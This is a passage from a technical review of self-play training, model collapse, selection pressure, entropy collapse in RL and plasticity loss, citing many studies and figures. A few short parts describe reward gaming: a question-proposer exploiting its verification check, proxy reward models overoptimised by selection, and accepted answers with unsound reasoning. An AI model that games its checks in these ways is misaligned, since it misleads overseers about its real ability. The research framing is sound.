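The second limit is strict for facts. In R-Zero, each round's weights depend only on the previous weights and on random numbers. If $X$ is some fact about the world and $W_t$ are the weights after $t$ rounds, then

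$$I(X; W_t) \le I(X; W_0),$$

where $I$ measures how much the weights reveal about $X$. No amount of self-play will tell the model the height of a mountain if pretraining left no trace of it. The limit is looser for reasoning, because a model can still work out the consequences of what it already has. AlphaZero became superhuman at Go with no human games, but the rules told it exactly who had won.

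SPICE tries to remove both causes by giving the proposer a document that the solver never sees. The proposer writes a question and takes the answer from the text. The solver attempts the question eight times, and a program checks each attempt against that answer. The proposer's reward is highest, at 1.0, when four of the eight attempts are right. It falls to 0.82 for six, 0.37 for seven and 0.04 for all eight.

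One document gave the diameters of the Sun and Moon and their role in eclipses. Early in training, the proposer used this document to generate a question about the Moon's diameter. A later problem described a fictional planet whose moon exactly covers its star, and required the solver to calculate the distance to the star from the sizes of the moon and star and the moon's distance.

Liu and colleagues trained four models on 20,000 documents and tested them on seven mathematics and four general reasoning benchmarks. They also ran Absolute Zero and R-Zero on the same models, and a version in which a fixed, stronger model (Qwen3-32B-Instruct) wrote the questions.

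| Model | Untrained | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | Fixed stronger proposer | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 35.8 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 43.0 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.0 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 45.6 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 21.0 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 28.2 | 32.4 |

SPICE did best on all four models. It even beat the stronger proposer, which had more knowledge than the solver but did not adapt to it.

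The most direct test of outside text is an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system. Qwen3-4B started at 35.8 and reached 43.9 with documents and 40.7 without them. The documents helped, but the model made about 60% of its gain without them. The test doesn't show whether they helped by suggesting new problems or by supplying correct answers.

### Outside text and a memory of past tasks

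*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, separates these roles better. The model writes whole environments instead of single questions. Each environment is a Python program, such as a puzzle or a game, that responds to the agent's moves and checks whether the agent has succeeded. The model, as designer, takes ideas from documents on mathematics and science, but the program does the scoring. The designer also uses a memory of past environments, which records how much there was to learn from each one.

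The designer writes a hint for every environment, and the agent plays each environment with and without the hint. If the agent wins 65% of the time with the hint and 30% without, the 35-point gap suggests that the environment is solvable but not yet mastered. The same model with the hint replaces the stronger reference agent that other methods need. The designer's reward combines this gap with a bonus for environments that the agent wins about half the time.

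Liu and colleagues tested versions of the system with parts removed, using the 30-billion-parameter model Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each version's score is its average over eight benchmarks in mathematics, science, coding and reasoning puzzles, taken at its best point in training.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 50.2 |
| Full SPADE | 58.3 |
| Without documents | 53.5 |
| Without memory | 53.2 |
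| Fixed environments that GPT-5.5 wrote in advance from documents | 53.0 |
| With documents, but no memory and no training for the designer | 40.5 |

Removing the documents lowered performance by 4.8 points, and removing the memory lowered it by 5.1. These losses add up to more than the full gain of 8.1, so the two parts seem to depend on each other. The 0.3-point difference between the losses means little because Liu and colleagues show only one training curve for each version.

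Using the best scores also hides how long the gains lasted. The versions without documents or without memory peaked near step 111 and then declined, falling below the untrained model on some benchmarks. Full SPADE was still strongest late in its 400-step run.

The documents mainly kept the environments varied. By one measure, SPADE produced 68 effectively different environments per 100 with documents and 4 per 100 without. At one point, the version without documents produced the same rotating maze 41 times in a row. But variety alone was not enough to improve the model. The version with an untrained designer and no memory produced environments as varied as full SPADE's, yet training on them left the model worse than it was before. Because that version lacked both designer training and memory, the comparison can't show which mattered more.

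Other work from 2026 helps explain why memory is useful. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes a "diversity illusion" in self-play: penalising repetition only within a batch, as R-Zero does, lets the proposer return to the same problems in later rounds, and problems worded differently may need almost the same reasoning. *R-Diverse* keeps a memory of earlier questions, compares questions by the skills they require, and reports gains over more rounds. *OCNR* finds that proposers drift towards problems the solver has already learned, so it rewards problems that are new to the solver. In *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026), the proposer stagnated early in training, around the point where the solver had stopped improving in earlier work.

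### Does training on model output cause collapse?

R-Zero's decline resembles model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models get steadily worse. Ilia Shumailov and co-workers described it in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new generation on text produced by the one before. Rare content disappeared first, and later generations produced increasingly repetitive or meaningless text.

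A simple case shows why. Take $n$ samples from a bell curve, calculate their mean and variance, draw $n$ new samples from a bell curve with those values, and repeat. A finite sample tends to understate the spread, so after $k$ generations the expected variance is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^k \sigma_0^2,$$

where $\sigma_0^2$ is the original variance. With 100 samples per generation, about 37% of the variance is left after 100 generations and less than 1% after 500. Rare values vanish because nothing brings them back once a sample has missed them.

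Matthias Gerstgrasser and co-workers replied in the same year that this happens because each generation throws away the earlier data. If every generation adds its output to the original data instead, the errors stay bounded. In their linear regression model, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. When the data accumulate, the noise from generation $i$ is diluted to about $1/i$ of the total and adds only $1/i^2$ to the squared error. The sum

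$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots = \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

never passes 1.64 times the first generation's error. Shumailov's own results point the same way, since keeping a tenth of the original data made the decline much smaller.

Elvis Dohmatob and co-workers showed that even when the original data is kept, a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. They too call this collapse, although the model need not get worse from one generation to the next.

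By 2026 much of the disagreement looks like a difference in experimental design. Studies that find collapse tend to use small models, train them on unfiltered output and measure how well they still predict the original text. Studies that find improvement tend to use more capable models, select the better outputs and measure task performance, so both results can be right. Selection adds information if the selector is reliable. A web that contains both old and new text is also closer to Gerstgrasser's case than to Shumailov's.

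Self-play falls somewhere between the two. Huang and colleagues suspect that model collapse contributed to R-Zero's decline, because the share of wrong answers alone didn't predict when it began. Using Gemini as the judge, they found that the smallest model started to decline when 71% of its official answers were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving at 49%. This is weak evidence of collapse, since a larger model may tolerate more errors. Reinforcement learning can also narrow a model's output through selection pressure rather than copying.

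### Facts, a checker or new problems

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested two uses of a checker separately. As in Absolute Zero, the solver had to predict the output of Python programs, and before training it was right 14% of the time. The researchers could use the checker, which executed the programs, to filter out those that failed or gave inconsistent outputs, to score the solver's answers, or to do both.

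Accuracy rose to between 67% and 71% with the filter on, even when the solver's reward depended only on agreement among its answers. Without the filter, accuracy fell below 1% in all four versions, including those that used the executor to score answers. Programs whose output depended on chance had filled the training set, so there was often no stable answer to learn. In the versions that rewarded agreement, the solver's answers soon agreed almost perfectly but were almost always wrong.

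The executor's scores did help in a second experiment, which used a tiny programming language whose programs can't give ambiguous outputs. Without the filter, solvers scored by the executor stayed near their initial accuracy of 53%, while those rewarded for agreement fell to 38% or 18%. A reliable checker therefore seems necessary to keep self-play from collapsing, but it doesn't have to score every answer. If the solver already gets some problems right, checking that each problem has a definite answer may be enough.

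*Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) shows that a checker also matters for questions about facts. The proposer starts with an answer and searches Wikipedia to build a difficult question around it. The solver must first answer the question using the pages the proposer found, which shows that the question makes sense. If it succeeds, it then tries to find the answer through its own searches. The full system raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average score on seven question-answering benchmarks from 41.5 to 49.5. In a separate test on simpler questions, the model scored 60.0 with this check and 49.5 without it.

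The proposer could exploit the check by reading five biographies and asking which subject was born first, a question that is easy to answer from those five pages but impossible to answer by searching the whole encyclopedia. Adding four unrelated pages to the check made such tricks harder. Like Absolute Zero and SPICE, the system is less self-sufficient than it sounds, because its starting answers came from public training sets. *Dr. Zero* (2026) goes further by training search agents without human-written questions or answers, but still relies on an external search system.

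Pu and colleagues found that even stable runs, which avoided collapse, hit a ceiling because the proposer could produce only so many new problems. SPADE gives the best evidence that outside material can raise that ceiling. Its documents don't supply the answers, so they probably help mostly by suggesting new problems, although they may also help the designer write environments that work.

Facts mainly affect which skills a model improves. When SPICE used only mathematics documents, Qwen3-4B averaged 53.4 in mathematics and 29.8 in general reasoning. With only general documents, it averaged 44.4 and 37.0. A model also needs new facts when a task requires information it never saw in pretraining. But documents alone help little, as SPADE's untrained designer showed.

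Self-play tends to collapse without a reliable checker and to stall without a supply of new problems, so these are the most important kinds of outside contact for sustained growth. None of these experiments ran long enough to show that having both makes growth open-ended. SPICE trained for 640 steps and SPADE for 400. Liu and colleagues also expect the base model to limit how complex SPADE's environments can become. A live connection to the world could supply new problems for much longer than a fixed set of documents, but it also makes a training run harder to contain.

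A reliable checker may be harder to find than new problems. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) points out that in areas with no automatic way to verify answers, even a problem's difficulty is poorly defined. A low score on an essay question might mean that the question was hard, that it made no sense or that the judge was wrong.

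## Selection pressure: too strict, too loose or aimed at a proxy

A reliable checker separates good variants from bad ones, but someone still has to decide how strongly to favour the good ones. Strong selection brings fast gains at first, but it uses up the variety that later gains would need. Suppose each variant leaves exact copies of itself in proportion to its score. In each round, the average score $\bar{f}$ rises by

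$$\Delta\bar{f} = \frac{\text{Var}(f)}{\bar{f}},$$

where $\text{Var}(f)$ is the variance of the scores, a measure of how much they differ. If half of the variants score 2 and half score 1, the average starts at 1.5 and climbs to 1.67, 1.80, 1.89 and 1.94 over four rounds. The gains shrink because fewer low scorers remain to be replaced. When every variant scores 2, the variance is zero and selection has nothing to work on until a new variant appears. Copying only the top scorers would reach that point in a single round, but it would also discard any low scorer whose descendants might have reached 3.

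Selection that is too weak leaves the outcome to chance, which biologists call drift. In a standard model with 100 individuals, a mutation with no effect still has a 1% chance of spreading to everyone. A mutation with a 5% advantage has a 4.8% chance, but one with a 0.01% advantage has a 1.005% chance, barely better than a mutation with no effect. Slightly harmful mutations spread almost as easily, and abilities that aren't tested tend to decay.

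### Rewarding novelty instead of progress

Strong selection can also favour the wrong variants, because the best route to a goal may first lead away from it. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley demonstrated this in 2011 by evolving small neural networks that steered simulated robots through a maze. In the ordinary version, robots scored higher the closer they finished to the exit, measured in a straight line. Some dead ends ran close to the exit, so robots stuck in them outscored robots partway along the true route.

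The alternative was novelty search, which ignored the exit and rewarded robots for stopping where no robot had stopped before. The novelty of a robot $x$ was

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i),$$

its average distance from the $k$ nearest stopping points, $\mu_1$ to $\mu_k$. These came from the current population and from an archive of earlier robots that had been novel in their time. The archive discouraged the search from returning to places it had already covered.

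| What selection rewarded | Easier maze, runs solved | Harder maze, runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the exit | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Nothing (random choice of parents) | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

Even in the easier maze, novelty search was about three times as fast as rewarding closeness to the goal. In the harder maze, rewarding closeness did no better than choosing parents at random.

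The comparison relies on a poor measure of progress. A designer with a map of the maze could have rewarded robots for shortening the remaining route to the exit, and that reward would not have led them into dead ends. But nobody has an equivalent map for an ambitious goal like creating a new branch of mathematics, so the maze represents the problem fairly.

A more serious objection is that novelty alone fails when there are too many useless ways to be different. Lehman and Stanley removed two of the maze's walls so that robots could wander off into empty space. Novelty search solved this maze in only 5 of 100 runs, and rewarding closeness to the goal solved it in 2. Novelty search rewarded every new stopping place outside the maze, though reaching one took no skill at getting around walls.

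Describing behaviour in more detail did not cause the same trouble. In the enclosed maze, novelty search worked about as well when the researchers described each robot by 200 points along its path instead of its final position. It did much worse, solving the maze in 11 of 40 runs, when they described each robot only by its distance from the exit, because robots in different places then counted as the same. Novelty search therefore still depends on a designer's judgement about which differences matter.

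### Keeping the best of each kind

Quality-diversity search is a compromise that rewards performance but only compares variants with others of the same kind. In MAP-Elites, a version that Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, the designer chooses a few features and divides their possible values into cells. For a walking robot, the features might be how much of the time each leg touches the ground. Each cell stores the best robot found so far with those features. The algorithm repeatedly picks a stored robot, alters a copy and tests it. The copy goes into the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or holds a robot that scored lower.

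Suppose the best hopping robot scores 10 and the best trotting robot scores 90. Ordinary selection would soon eliminate the hopper. MAP-Elites keeps it until a better hopper appears, and one of the hopper's altered copies may be a trotter that scores 95. POET's transfers between obstacle courses preserve stepping stones in a similar way.

The grid also limits the trouble that novelty search had in the open maze. Robots outside the maze could fill only the cells set aside for them, so they couldn't displace the robots inside. But a fixed grid has its own plateau. Two features with ten levels each make 100 cells, and once each cell holds the best possible occupant, no further gain is possible. Adding features helps for a while, but ten features with ten levels each would make ten billion cells, far too many to fill.

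AlphaEvolve borrows from MAP-Elites as well as using islands.

### A pass mark instead of a ranking

Lehman and Stanley had proposed another remedy in 2010, which was to let a robot compete on novelty only if it stayed inside the maze. This was an early use of a minimal criterion. Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, made such a pass mark one of four conditions that they believe any open-ended evolving system must meet:

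- Individuals must pass a nontrivial minimal criterion before they can reproduce.
- New individuals must create new ways to pass it, as trees made giraffes possible.
- Individuals must decide for themselves where and how they interact with the world.
- The possible size and complexity of individuals must have no limit in principle.

They leave open whether meeting all four would be enough. They omit competition because ranking individuals risks discarding those whose descendants would have evolved in new directions.

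To test the conditions, Soros and Stanley built Chromaria, a flat world of coloured creatures. Each creature moves around until its neural network makes it try to plant itself. The attempt succeeds if its body's colours are close enough to those its sensors detect at that spot. A successful planter stays there permanently, so its body adds new colours that later creatures can match. It also joins a queue of up to 100 parents, which take turns reproducing regardless of how they compare with one another.

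The 2014 experiment made planted bodies invisible to the other creatures' sensors, so the creatures could no longer create opportunities for one another. Over 50,000 reproductions, the population spread to new places and colours in every ordinary run but in none of the altered ones. The creatures' paths were also more than twice as varied in the ordinary runs. Each version had only five runs in each of two worlds, but the difference was large and consistent.

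In *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution* (2016), Soros, Cheney and Stanley varied how closely the colours had to match. They sorted the creatures into 216 colour types and followed each run for 350,000 reproductions.

| Match required | Colour types found during a run | Separate colour groups at one time | Share of creatures that planted successfully |
|---|---|---|---|
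| 95% | 51 | 1.3 | rose |
| 87.5% | 178.5 | 2.2 | rose |
| 75% | 216 | 8.6 | rose |
| None, everyone reproduced | 216 | 12.2 | fell to zero |

With the strictest pass mark, the population stayed close to its magenta and blue ancestor. Many creatures still passed, and the success rate roughly doubled over time, as it did with the looser pass marks. A strict criterion can therefore hold evolution back even when many individuals reproduce, because it limits how different they can be.

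The lowest pass mark produced the widest range of behaviour. Without any pass mark, the colours were at least as varied, but the creatures lost their skills. Many crashed into walls, and eventually none tried to plant, even though any attempt would have succeeded. Mutations had destroyed the ability to plant, which selection no longer maintained. Colour counts alone could have made this decay look like the most open-ended result.

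Soros and colleagues conclude that open-ended evolution needs a minimal criterion. The loss of planting supports this conclusion for behaviour. Their description of the world as stagnant is less convincing, because the landscape stopped changing only when nobody planted, and the bodies of the breeding population remained varied. The two papers also leave half of the proposed conditions untested, since neither reports an experiment that removed the creatures' choice of where to plant or capped their complexity.

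### Spending entropy for performance

Language models also lose variety under selection, including in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks the answers. Researchers track the remaining variety by measuring entropy, $H$, the model's average uncertainty about which token to write next. The quantity $e^H$ is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between at a typical step.

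Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 open models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and coding problems. Entropy fell steeply at first and then declined towards zero, while accuracy rose quickly and levelled off. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 training steps used up 73% of the entropy and brought 76% of the gain. In these runs, performance $R$ followed

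$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b,$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the training data. When the entropy reaches zero, $e^H$ is 1 and the model has one option left at each step, so performance cannot rise above $b - a$. To illustrate, take $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.8$. Accuracy is then 35% with 1.5 effective options, 44% with 1.2 and 47% with 1.1. The ceiling is 50%, however long training continues.

For the Qwen2.5 models, the law's curves, fitted to the first 36 training steps, also predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with a typical error of about one percentage point. Three training algorithms gave the same curve for one of these models, which suggests that the ceiling depends more on the model and its data than on the algorithm.

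Entropy falls because training mostly rewards what the model already prefers. Suppose a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, an entropy of 0.47 bits. If the common answer is right and training raises it to 95%, entropy drops to 0.29 bits. If the rare answer is right and training raises it to 20%, entropy rises to 0.72 bits. For the basic policy-gradient method of reinforcement learning, Cui and colleagues give the general rule as

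$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\text{Cov}(\log \pi, \pi A),$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the training step, $\pi$ is the probability of a choice and $A$ is how much better than average that choice turns out to be. A pretrained model's favourite choices are usually its better ones, so the covariance is mostly positive and entropy keeps falling.

Rewarding entropy directly, the obvious remedy, worked badly. A small bonus had little effect, a large one made entropy explode, and one in between kept entropy steady without improving accuracy. Cui and colleagues had more success targeting the tiny fraction of tokens that contribute most to a simpler covariance, between $\log \pi$ and $A$. Their Clip-Cov method leaves some of these tokens out of the update, and KL-Cov penalises changes to the tokens' probabilities.

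| Training method | Average score, Qwen2.5-7B | Average score, Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

On AIME 2025, a hard competition test, KL-Cov raised the larger model's score from 16.2 to 30.8. These gains show that the ceiling in the formula applies to training that does nothing to preserve entropy, and is not a fixed limit on the model.

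But preserving more entropy is not always better. Cui and colleagues held entropy at different levels and found no relationship between the level and the model's performance. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) reports that performance fell both when entropy collapsed and when it exploded. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) found that simple entropy bonuses often led to incoherent text. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points to studies in which reducing entropy improved performance, and asks whether entropy affects performance at all.

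Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, explain much of the disagreement by separating useful variety from useless variety. If a model answers a problem correctly with probability $p$, the entropy of its complete answers is

$$H = h(p) + p\,H_{\text{right}} + (1-p)\,H_{\text{wrong}},$$

where $h(p)$ is the uncertainty about whether it will succeed, and the other terms measure the variety among right and wrong answers. Suppose a model is right half the time, always by the same method, and otherwise makes one of eight equally likely mistakes. Its entropy is $1 + 0 + 0.5 \times 3 = 2.5$ bits. If training makes it always right, using two methods equally often, entropy falls to 1 bit even though the model now knows more ways to succeed.

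Yu and colleagues compared six training methods on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. One method drove entropy close to zero early in training and still reached 61% and 71% on a mathematics benchmark. Another, Clip-Cov, gave the best average with the smaller model, but with the larger one its accuracy on the same benchmark fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps. The researchers ran each method only once per model size, so the ranking of methods is uncertain. In all 12 trained models, wrong answers had higher token entropy than right ones. Training also narrowed the range of correct solution methods in every model where the researchers could measure it, so some of the lost variety was useful.

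Fine-tuning can use up the variety in a model's outputs before reinforcement learning starts. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) therefore proposes measuring entropy beforehand to check whether this has happened.

### New abilities or sharper old ones?

If training only selects among answers the model could already give, it may make the model more reliable without adding any ability. Yang Yue and co-workers argued in 2025 that this is mostly what RLVR does. They compared models before and after RLVR, giving each one many attempts at every problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew.

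A model that solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt has probability $1 - (1-p)^k$ of solving it at least once in $k$ attempts. Suppose a base model solves one problem half the time and another 2% of the time, while the trained model solves the first 95% of the time and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the trained model averages 47.5% and the base model 26%. With 100 attempts, the trained model averages 50% and the base model 93%.

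Researchers at Nvidia reached a different conclusion the same year with ProRL. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on varied tasks, including logic puzzles, and took measures to keep its entropy from collapsing. They reported that the model solved some problems that its base model failed on every attempt, and that it improved most where the base model had been weak. On this view, Yue's models had trained too briefly and on too narrow a range of problems.

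Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, tries to settle the matter with a theorem. In Liu's model, training shifts weight among a set of strategies that the base model already has. If strategy $j$ starts with weight $w_{0,j}$ and solves an average share $f_j$ of the problems, its weight after an amount of training $\tau$ is proportional to

$$w_{0,j}\,e^{\tau f_j}.$$

The strategies' weights must add up to one, so giving more weight to some means giving less to others. Liu proves that if each strategy is the only way to solve certain problems, any improvement in average success on the first attempt makes the model worse at some problem. If the hardest problems also depend on strategies with below-average success, the base model must overtake the trained one given enough attempts. But the trade-off disappears if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem.

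Cui's law follows from the same model if we also assume that the strategies start with equal weight and that their success rates are evenly spread just below the best rate, $b$. After some training, average success falls short of $b$ by about $1/\tau$. The effective number of strategies still in use, $e^H$, also shrinks in proportion to $1/\tau$, so the shortfall is proportional to $e^H$. The ceiling is therefore what we would expect from selection on a fixed stock of variants.

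Liu concludes that reinforcement learning cannot expand what a model can solve, but the proof assumes a fixed set of strategies. The theorem shows the downside of selecting among existing strategies. ProRL's supporters believe that training also creates new ones, and the theorem can't rule that out.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a model learns nothing from problems it never solves. This makes it harder for the model to develop new strategies, because those are the problems that most require them. The paper argues that a curriculum can help the model learn from these problems and extend the range of what it can solve.

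A curriculum could work by making a model more reliable at the individual steps of a solution. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts, so training on that problem alone is impractical. If training on easier problems raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it will solve the hard problem 36% of the time. For practical purposes this ability is new, even though the model could already do each step some of the time.

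This makes the dispute partly a matter of definition, and the usual test can't fully resolve it. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) samples 256 answers to each problem and counts the problem as newly solved if the trained model gets it right at least once and the base model never does. A base model that succeeds on 0.2% of attempts has a 60% chance of failing all 256, so some problems counted as newly solved will be ones the base model could already solve occasionally. The test can also overstate a base model's ability. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses have a 23% chance of including the right one.

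Sharpening seems to better describe short training on a fixed set of problems, where entropy collapses and the range of correct methods narrows. The case for new abilities is stronger when training is long and varied and includes problems that lead up to the hard ones. Such training adds new variation as well as selection.

### Scores that outgrow abilities

A score can also go on rising after the ability it stands for has stopped improving. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this in 2022 with two reward models. A large one played the part of true human judgement, and a smaller proxy learned to imitate it. In one experiment, a language model wrote $n$ answers to each request and the proxy picked its favourite. As $n$ grew, the proxy's scores kept rising, but the gain in true quality followed

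$$d(\alpha - \beta d), \quad \text{where } d = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}}.$$

Here $d$ measures how far selection has moved the chosen answers from the model's usual ones, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. True quality peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and falls back to its starting level at twice that distance. Mild selection picks mostly good answers, but extreme selection increasingly picks answers whose proxy scores are too high.

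Cui and colleagues suggest that verifiable rewards remove the gap between the proxy and the truth. These rewards do narrow it, but Yu and colleagues point out that checking a final answer does not check the reasoning behind it. Suppose the share of a model's answers that are accepted rises from 60% to 80%, while the share of accepted answers with sound reasoning falls from 90% to 67.5%. The score rises by a third, but the share of all answers that are both correct and soundly reasoned stays at 54%.

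The robots in Lehman and Stanley's open maze had the same problem with a different score. They could earn novelty indefinitely by stopping in new places outside the maze, without getting any better at solving mazes. To detect such false growth, researchers need a separate test of the ability they want. They can't use that test to select variants, because it would then become another proxy.

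## The supply of new variation: representation, plasticity and self-modification

Even with a perfect test, a system can select only from the variants it produces. If its medium, such as a programming language or a set of building blocks, can't express anything better, a larger population or stronger selection won't help. POET's first version stalled this way because it described obstacle courses with only a few numbers, which limited the range of courses it could produce.

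### Longer programs that did nothing new

In Tierra, Thomas Ray's world of self-copying programs, longer programs need more processor time to copy themselves, so short ones have an advantage if every program gets the same amount. In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Standish removed this advantage by giving each program time in proportion to its length, then measured whether the programs became more complex.

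Length alone would be a misleading measure, because a program can contain instructions that make no difference. Tierra's language has 32 instructions, so there are $32^{\ell}$ possible programs of length $\ell$. If $M$ of them behave in the same way as a given program, that program's complexity, counted in instructions, is

$$C = \ell - \log_{32} M.$$

A program of 80 instructions, 20 of which could be anything, has $M = 32^{20}$ and a complexity of 60. To decide whether two programs behaved the same way, Standish set programs against one another in pairs and compared the results. Estimating $M$ took nearly eight years of processor time, spread over many processors.

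Over six billion executed instructions, program length rose from 80 to as much as 526 instructions, but complexity did not rise. The 80-instruction ancestor had an estimated complexity of 70, the highest of the 26 types that Standish analysed. The nine types that appeared after the first two billion instructions scored between 26 and 44, although one of them was 397 instructions long.

This was a single run, and not an especially long one. Standish's explanation is that programs in Tierra and Avida quickly exhaust the possibilities of a fairly simple environment. Avida's programs did become more complex when researchers added computing tasks and rewarded success at them, but someone has to keep adding tasks for complexity to keep growing.

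*Genesis* (Sharma, 2026), a small study, removed the fitness function from a digital world and let physical limits determine which organisms survived. Evolution stayed active in 7 of 12 runs, but complexity levelled off at a similar height in all seven. In a later experiment, organisms could leave lasting chemicals behind, but they behaved no differently from a control group whose deposits had no effect. Sharma suspects that the world's fixed physics limits complexity, which is plausible but untested.

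### When parts can combine into larger wholes

Hash Chemistry, a family of models that Hiroki Sayama started, has a medium that can't run out in this way. Its world contains particles of many types, and a group of particles can compete and reproduce as a single individual. A hash function, which is a fixed formula that turns an input of any length into a random-looking number, gives each group a score between 0 and 1. Groups with higher scores tend to replace groups with lower ones.

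When groups count as individuals, the number of possible individuals jumps, which Horiguchi and Sayama (2026), in *Hash Chemistry*, call a "cardinality leap". With 1,000 types of particle, there are 500,500 possible pairs and about 167 million possible triples. If the scores are spread evenly, the best single particle will fall short of a perfect score by about one part in 1,000, and the best pair by about one part in 500,000. A population that has found the best single particle can therefore still improve by forming pairs, then triples, and so on without end.

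Tierra's programs could also grow longer, but most of what they added had no effect. Hash Chemistry is designed so that every added particle gives the group a new score. The score doesn't measure any ability, so the model shows how growth could continue, but not that the results would be useful.

Selection also seems to need a definite unit to copy, so a vast space of possibilities is not enough. One version put the particles on a grid but didn't define which of them belonged to the same individual, and it showed no meaningful adaptation. The next version treated each connected cluster of occupied cells as an individual, and its clusters adapted and grew.

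Horiguchi and Sayama then ran this version for longer and on larger grids. On grids up to 300 cells wide, clusters typically stayed at two or three cells, but new patterns kept appearing. At the widths tested from 320 to 400 cells, a giant cluster of tens of thousands of cells took over in at least half of the runs. A giant cluster could take over without a high score because the model starts each contest by picking occupied cells at random. Clusters with more cells therefore enter more contests and get more chances to copy themselves. In these runs, average scores tended to fall as average size rose.

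The edges of the grid had prevented this takeover on small grids by cutting off growing clusters. When the researchers joined opposite edges, giants appeared in 29 of 30 runs, including on the small grids, and filled about 65% of the space. A measure based on size would have counted this as a sharp rise in complexity. A better way to increase variety was to let the outcome of some contests depend on the particular pair of rivals, as in rock-paper-scissors. The number of different patterns was highest when about 40% of contests worked this way.

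### Networks that lose the ability to learn

A neural network can also run out of variation. Its units start with random weights, so they respond to different features of the input, and training strengthens the responses that help. If training goes on long enough, many units become almost inactive or duplicate one another, so the network has less to build on when it has to learn something new. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. It differs from forgetting, in which a network gets worse at tasks it has already learned.

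Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, tested whether a network gradually loses its ability to learn new tasks. They paired up the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to make a long series of tasks, such as telling cats from houses. For each task, the network trained on 1,200 images and then classified 200 new ones. The tasks did not get harder, so falling accuracy would mean that the network was learning less well.

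The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which can only add up weighted pixel values. An earlier version, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), reports a drop from 89% to 77%.

The loss can happen even if the task stays the same. In another experiment, an ant-like robot learned to walk on simulated ground that never changed. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed every time. In reinforcement learning, the data can change even when the environment doesn't, because they change whenever the learner's behaviour does.

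The remedy that Dohare and colleagues propose, continual backpropagation, keeps adding new random units during training. It tracks how much each unit contributes with a running average,

$$u \leftarrow 0.99\,u + 0.01\,|h|\sum_k |w_k|,$$

where $h$ is the unit's current output and the $w_k$ are the weights that carry it to the next layer. Every so often, the algorithm takes the unit with the lowest $u$, gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. The new unit therefore has no immediate effect on what the network does. It also has zero utility, so the algorithm must protect it from replacement until it has had time to become useful. In one experiment, a layer of 512 units had about one replacement every 200 updates.

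This method did best over 5,000 ImageNet tasks and kept the robot improving throughout its 50-million-step run. Penalising large weights adds no randomness, yet it also let the image network keep improving for at least 5,000 tasks. It worked less well for the robot, whose weights became too small for it to commit to good behaviour. Still, the image result suggests that Dohare and colleagues go too far when they conclude from these experiments that sustained learning requires a random component.

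Language models can lose plasticity too, although larger ones take longer. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models with 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of text each time. After each cycle, a copy of the model learned Vietnamese, which was not one of the eight. At first, more training on the other languages helped with Vietnamese, but eventually every model got worse at learning it. The number of language blocks before this happened roughly followed

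$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5}\,P^{0.83},$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters, leaving out those that represent the vocabulary. Doubling a model's size therefore delays the loss by a factor of about 1.8.

On this trend, a model with one billion parameters would start to lose plasticity after 1.8 trillion tokens, and one with seven billion after about 9 trillion. The first estimate fits earlier work in which billion-parameter models became harder to fine-tune after training on more than 2 trillion tokens. The second is an extrapolation to a model 22 times larger than any in the experiment. The measured effect was also small enough that differences between the training languages could hide it. But three of the smaller models lost plasticity even when they trained on all eight languages mixed together, so abrupt changes of task can't be the only cause.

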